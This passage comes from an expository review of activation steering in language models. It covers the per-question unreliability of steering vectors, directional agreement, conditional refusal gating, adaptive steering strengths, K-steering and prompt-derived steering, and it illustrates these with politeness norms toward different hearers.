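Early studies of steering mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured the effect on each question in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They tested two models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about traits such as sycophancy. For each set, they computed a difference-of-means vector and added it at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then measured how steeply the log-odds of the answer showing the trait rose with the strength. This slope varied widely between questions within every set. In several sets, it was negative for almost half of the questions, meaning that steering towards the trait made the answer showing it less likely on those questions.

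A good average can hide such failures. If a vector raises the log-odds by 3 on 55 per cent of questions and lowers them by 1 on the rest, the average effect is still 1.2.

Part of the unevenness came from the answer format. The vectors often worked better when the desired answer was labelled with one letter rather than the other, or was "Yes" rather than "No", although Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and the Yes/No answers in the examples used to compute the vectors. The sets that were easier to steer in one model were largely also easier to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so reliability depends more on the behaviour and its examples than on the model.

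They also changed the prompt to encourage or discourage each trait, and found that a vector tended to transfer better between two prompts if the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. A model that follows a context-dependent norm behaves differently with a sister than with a manager, so a vector would probably transfer badly between those contexts.

Later work found the same unevenness. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 sets of questions on Llama 2 7B. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the questions overall, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across sets. Increasing the steering strength is a poor remedy. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts.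 A strength of 8 steered nearly all of them, but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) instead predicts whether steering will succeed from how it changes a model's activations, and uses the predictions to choose better settings.

### When examples point the same way

A difference-of-means vector is an average, and an average represents its examples well only if they are alike. Joschka Braun's master's thesis measures this by directional agreement. Let dᵢ be the activation for an answer that shows the behaviour minus the activation for one that does not, both for question i. The steering vector s is the mean of these differences, and

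agreement = average over i of (dᵢ · s) / (|dᵢ| |s|)

Each term is the cosine of the angle between one difference and the steering vector. It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Sets of questions with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

The invented example below gives a formal and a casual reply to each of three hearers. The left half shows the formal reply minus the casual one. The right half shows the appropriate reply minus the inappropriate one, which reverses the order for the sister because the casual reply suits her.

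| Hearer | Formal minus casual | Cosine with mean | Appropriate minus inappropriate | Cosine with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | (4, 1) | 0.97 | (4, 1) | 0.98 |
| Stranger | (4, 0) | 1.00 | (4, 0) | 0.89 |
| Sister | (4, −1) | 0.97 | (−4, 1) | −0.76 |
| Average | (4, 0) | 0.98 | (1.33, 0.67) | 0.37 |

The activations are the same in both halves, but agreement falls from 0.98 to 0.37. Adding the appropriateness vector, on the right, would wrongly make a reply to the sister more formal. The vector is also short, because the sister's difference cancels much of the others. Braun found that a steering vector much shorter than the differences it is computed from is another sign that they disagree. The differences in the table average 1.02 times the vector's length for formality and 2.7 times for appropriateness.

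Agreement should therefore be low for a norm that requires different changes in different contexts, unless the model also represents appropriateness. Suppose the activations have a third coordinate, which is 5 higher for the appropriate reply whoever the hearer is. The differences become (4, 1, 5), (4, 0, 5) and (−4, 1, 5), and agreement rises to 0.81. Researchers could measure agreement as a quick test before steering. The more formal reply would need to be appropriate in about half of the test pairs, since otherwise high agreement could reflect formality alone.

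Even when agreement is high, the resulting vector may not be the only one that works. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had pairwise cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they steered about equally well. All of this evidence comes from one model released in 2023 and from multiple-choice questions, none of which varied the hearer. Nobody has yet tested the prediction that norms would score low.

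### One act on different grounds

A pharmacist may refuse to sell a medicine because it would harm the customer, or because the manager has told staff not to sell anything until the till is fixed. The pharmacist may use the same words in both cases, even though the norms behind them differ. Does a language model also distinguish between these kinds of refusal?

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared refusals that arise from safety training with refusals that occur only because the model was instructed to refuse everything. They tried to control each kind with one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. One direction was enough to control the safety refusals, but five did not reliably control the instructed ones. Directions found for safety refusals also had little effect on instructed refusals.

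The study covers two small models, one behaviour and 50 test requests per condition. Wang and colleagues also derived the directions for the two kinds of refusal from different types of examples, which may explain some of the contrast. The failure of five directions does not show that instructed refusal needs six or more, because better examples might yield a single direction that works. Still, the result is a reason not to name a vector after an act, since a vector computed from deference to managers may fail to control deference to customers, even if the sentences look the same.

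### Adding a vector only when a condition holds

If one vector suits only some contexts, an experimenter can restrict it to those contexts. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, do this with two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector. The condition vector c serves only to recognize a type of prompt:

h' = h + g · αv

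The gate g is 1 if the similarity between h and c passes a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The vectors c and v are each the first principal component of activations from contrasting examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. A search finds the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison (above or below θ) that best separate the training prompts. Once a prompt meets the condition, the method adds v at every later step.

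They tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that three of the models refused.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, gated | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Without the gate, the same behaviour vector also made the models refuse harmless requests. Conditions can be combined with "or", and reversing the comparison gives "not", so one rule can make a model refuse everything except questions about health. Such rules worked better for topics unlike the others, so restricting a model to hate speech, an extreme test case, was easier than restricting it to legal opinions. By the same logic, a gate should distinguish a sister from a manager more easily than a manager from a senior client.

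The similarity measure ignores sign, which matters for social scales. It is the cosine between h and the projection of h onto c, which equals |h · c| / (|h| |c|), so opposite activations get the same score. If c = (1, 0) represents social distance and the activations are (3, 4) for a manager and (−3, 4) for a sister, both score 0.6, and no threshold separates them. A signed projection would avoid this problem.

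### A gate for the sister

In the earlier example of a model whose replies all had a politeness of 6, the best constant shift hardly reduced the error. Suppose adding v raises politeness by one point, and a condition vector c can be used to detect family members. Two possible rules both add −4v for family, but the first adds nothing for everyone else and the second adds 1.5v.

| Hearer | Target | Unsteered | Family only | Family and others |
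|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Sister | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Manager | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Mean squared error | | 7 | 1.67 | 0.17 |

The norm is in the rule that connects the two vectors, which consists of the threshold, the signs and the strengths. The vector c distinguishes family from other people, and v changes politeness, but someone who had both vectors would still not know whether to be polite to a sister. In a society that expects formality at home and ease with outsiders, the rule might use the same c and v but add 2v for family and −2v for everyone else.

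In the refusal experiment with Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the search chose a rule that adds the refusal vector when a request's similarity to the harmfulness vector falls below 0.048. The rule therefore treated requests that were less aligned with the harmfulness vector as harmful, and only the rule determined which side of the threshold counted as harmful.

A gate can also misclassify the hearer. If the family-only rule classifies the manager as a relative, politeness drops from 6 to 2 and the squared error rises from 4 to 36. Suppose the three hearers are equally common and the gate misclassifies each with probability ε. The mean squared error is then (5 + 72ε) / 3, which is below the unsteered value of 7 only if ε is less than about 0.22. A gate for familiarity is more likely to stay below this error rate than one for power, since models judged familiarity in film dialogue nearly as well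 as people did but judged power badly.

Separate rules also become unwieldy, since setting a steering strength for each of the 125 combinations of distance, power and imposition would amount to writing out the norm by hand. If the three factors are additive, as in Brown and Levinson's formula, a single equation could give the strength for every combination.

### Strength set by the current activation

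Several methods already calculate the strength from the activation. One of them, MERA, uses

α = max[0, (λ − v · h) / |v|²]

This raises the dot product of the activation with v to the target λ, unless it is already higher. In-Distribution Steering, by Vogels and colleagues, chooses the greatest strength at which the steered activation still resembles activations from examples of the desired behaviour. It reduces the activations to the principal components that account for 40 per cent of their variance. It then measures the distance from the desired examples, giving less weight to directions in which those examples vary a lot, and accepts any point within the distance that covers the nearest 95 per cent of them. The method finds the strength by solving a quadratic equation. If no strength brings the activation close enough, it uses the one that comes closest.

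Vogels and colleagues tested six models on seven tasks with one-word answers and three with longer text. They scored each method by the share of unwanted answers that steering corrected, and gave negative scores when steering did harm. The table shows their results averaged over models and tasks. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is, so lower values suggest more natural text.

| Method | One-word answers | Longer text | Perplexity of longer text |
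|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.38 | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |

In longer text, MERA sometimes steered so strongly at token after token that the output collapsed into fragments. The advantage of Vogels and colleagues' method over fixed-strength steering may come partly from steering more strongly rather than from adjusting the strength better. In the one model for which they report average strengths, their method steered 1.5 to 4 times as strongly as the fixed strength of 1, depending on the task.

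In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tried a simpler rule on models summarizing texts. They skipped steering at any token where the activation already projected further along the steering vector than the average positive example. This reduced steering's damage to the text but also weakened its control over properties such as readability.

All of these methods adjust to a reply's current projection on the steering vector, but a norm also changes what that projection should be. Suppose replies to the sister, the stranger and the manager already have the right projections of 2, 7 and 8 on a vector of length 1. With λ = 7, MERA leaves the replies to the stranger and the manager unchanged but raises the projection of the reply to the sister to 7, although 2 was right.

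The remedy is a target that depends on the hearer. Let w be a vector whose dot product with the activation, plus a constant b, gives the politeness that the context requires. Then

α = (w · h + b − v · h) / |v|²

The vectors v and w are the same in every context, but the steering is negative for an overly polite reply to the sister and positive for a blunt reply to the manager. If Brown and Levinson are right, w would measure the sum of distance, power and imposition. The formula works only as well as the model represents those three factors. It cannot change the kind of politeness, because it always moves the activation along v.

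### A new direction for each input

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, let the direction vary too. Their method, K-steering, trains a small neural network with two hidden layers to classify activations by style. To steer, it computes a loss L, which is low when the classifier gives high scores to the desired styles and low scores to the unwanted ones. It then moves the activation in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

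h' = h − α∇L(h)

K-steering's classifier has hidden layers, so the gradient of such a loss depends on h. If the classifier were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere and K-steering would reduce to a fixed vector. The method can also take several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each.

In the earlier four-case example, the score 1 − a − f + 2af was 1 when the deference of the request (f) matched the distance of the addressee (a) and 0 otherwise. Its derivative with respect to f is 2a − 1, which is −1 for the sister (a = 0) and 1 for a stranger (a = 1). Following the gradient would therefore make a request to the sister blunter and a request to a stranger more deferential.

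But the score also depends on a, with derivative 2f − 1. For a deferential request to the sister, where a = 0 and f = 1, the full gradient is (1, −1). A step in this direction makes the request blunter, but it also makes the model represent the sister as more distant. Half a step raises the score from 0 to 0.5. A whole step ends at a = 1 and f = 0, a blunt request to an apparent stranger, and the score is 0 again. Changing only f, from 1 to 0, would have raised the score to 1. An experimenter who steers towards appropriateness must therefore leave the part of the activation that represents the hearer unchanged.

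Oozeer and colleagues steered only style. They tested six conversational tones and ten styles of debate, alone and in combinations of two or three. For each method, they used the strongest steering at which GPT-4o-mini still rated the text coherent. A separate classifier on the final layer measured how much steering raised the probability of the desired styles. The table averages five pairings of model and data set. It also shows how often a language-model judge chose K-steering in the cases where the classifier measured its largest advantage over difference-of-means vectors.

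| Styles combined | Difference of means | K-steering | Judge preferred K-steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.18 | 0.42 | 4 of 5 |
| Two | 0.14 | 0.19 | 4 of 5 |
| Three | 0.04 | 0.08 | 2 of 5 |

Oozeer and colleagues write that K-steering beat the fixed vectors in every case, but their own figures for two tones in Mistral are 0.09 for K-steering and 0.12 for difference of means. The classifier's scores may be biased towards K-steering, which is designed to produce the desired output from a similar classifier. The judge's scores are a more independent measure, and they were least favourable to K-steering for combinations of three styles, although it was designed for combinations. When both methods steered at every layer, neither was clearly better.

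K-steering did less damage to other abilities than difference-of-means vectors did. Llama-3.2-3B answered about 57 per cent of questions on a general knowledge test correctly with or without K-steering, but between 44 and 56 per cent with difference-of-means vectors.

The classifier could have learned the rule from its labels, as a powerful probe could, so successful steering would not show that the model itself represented the norm.

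### Describing the context in the prompt

Including the sentence "I'm writing to my manager" in a prompt also makes a model's activations depend on the context. But while the experimenter supplies the rule for a gate, a prompted model has to apply whatever it learned in training about how people write to managers.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treat prompting as a form of steering. They take a reply written under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and compute the activations for the same reply with and without the instruction. The difference at each token is the vector that the prompt in effect adds. Its length varied greatly, with strong changes at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount everywhere. They then trained a replacement for the prompt:

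h' = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

w determines how strongly to steer at each token, and z is the direction of the change. If w · h + b were positive only for distant hearers, this would act as a gate whose strength varies gradually. But Heyman and Vandeputte trained it to imitate prompts for single traits, so they did not test whether it can adapt to a hearer.

The method beat other kinds of steering and compared well with prompting on *AxBench* and on a test of personas. No earlier steering method had matched prompting on *AxBench*. Prompting still did better on a test of complex instructions.

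How steering compares with prompting also depends on the model's size and the task. In the summarization study, Braun and colleagues tested steering, prompting and both together, using 13 models in all. For Llama 1B, prompting for an optimistic or a pessimistic summary produced average sentiment scores of 0.27 and −0.30, while steering at a strength of 2 produced 0.79 and −0.55. In larger models, the two methods had about equally strong effects. Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries, but steering at strengths above 2 led to repetition and invented facts. Using both together gave the most control relative to the loss of quality. With Gemma 12B, the combination shifted sentiment by about 0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of 1.5 for the same shift.

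Lee, Padhi and colleagues restricted models to answering one type of request. For most types, their gate worked better than a prompt with the same restriction. But for cultural knowledge, naming the country in the prompt worked better than adding a country vector. These results may reflect how well the models follow instructions, and the models Lee, Padhi and colleagues used are several generations old.

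None of these studies uses a norm of speech to compare a gate with a prompt that describes the hearer. A fair comparison would have to include conversations that never state the relationship between speaker and hearer. In those conversations, a prompt that identifies the hearer as the manager would supply information that the gate has to detect from context, so the gate should be compared with a prompt that only asks the model to consider who is listening.

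Prompts are more practical than gates for handling private understandings between people. Two sisters who always greet each other with insults can explain this to a model in one sentence. Training a gate would require examples of their conversations and other people's, and the resulting rule would be useless to anyone else.
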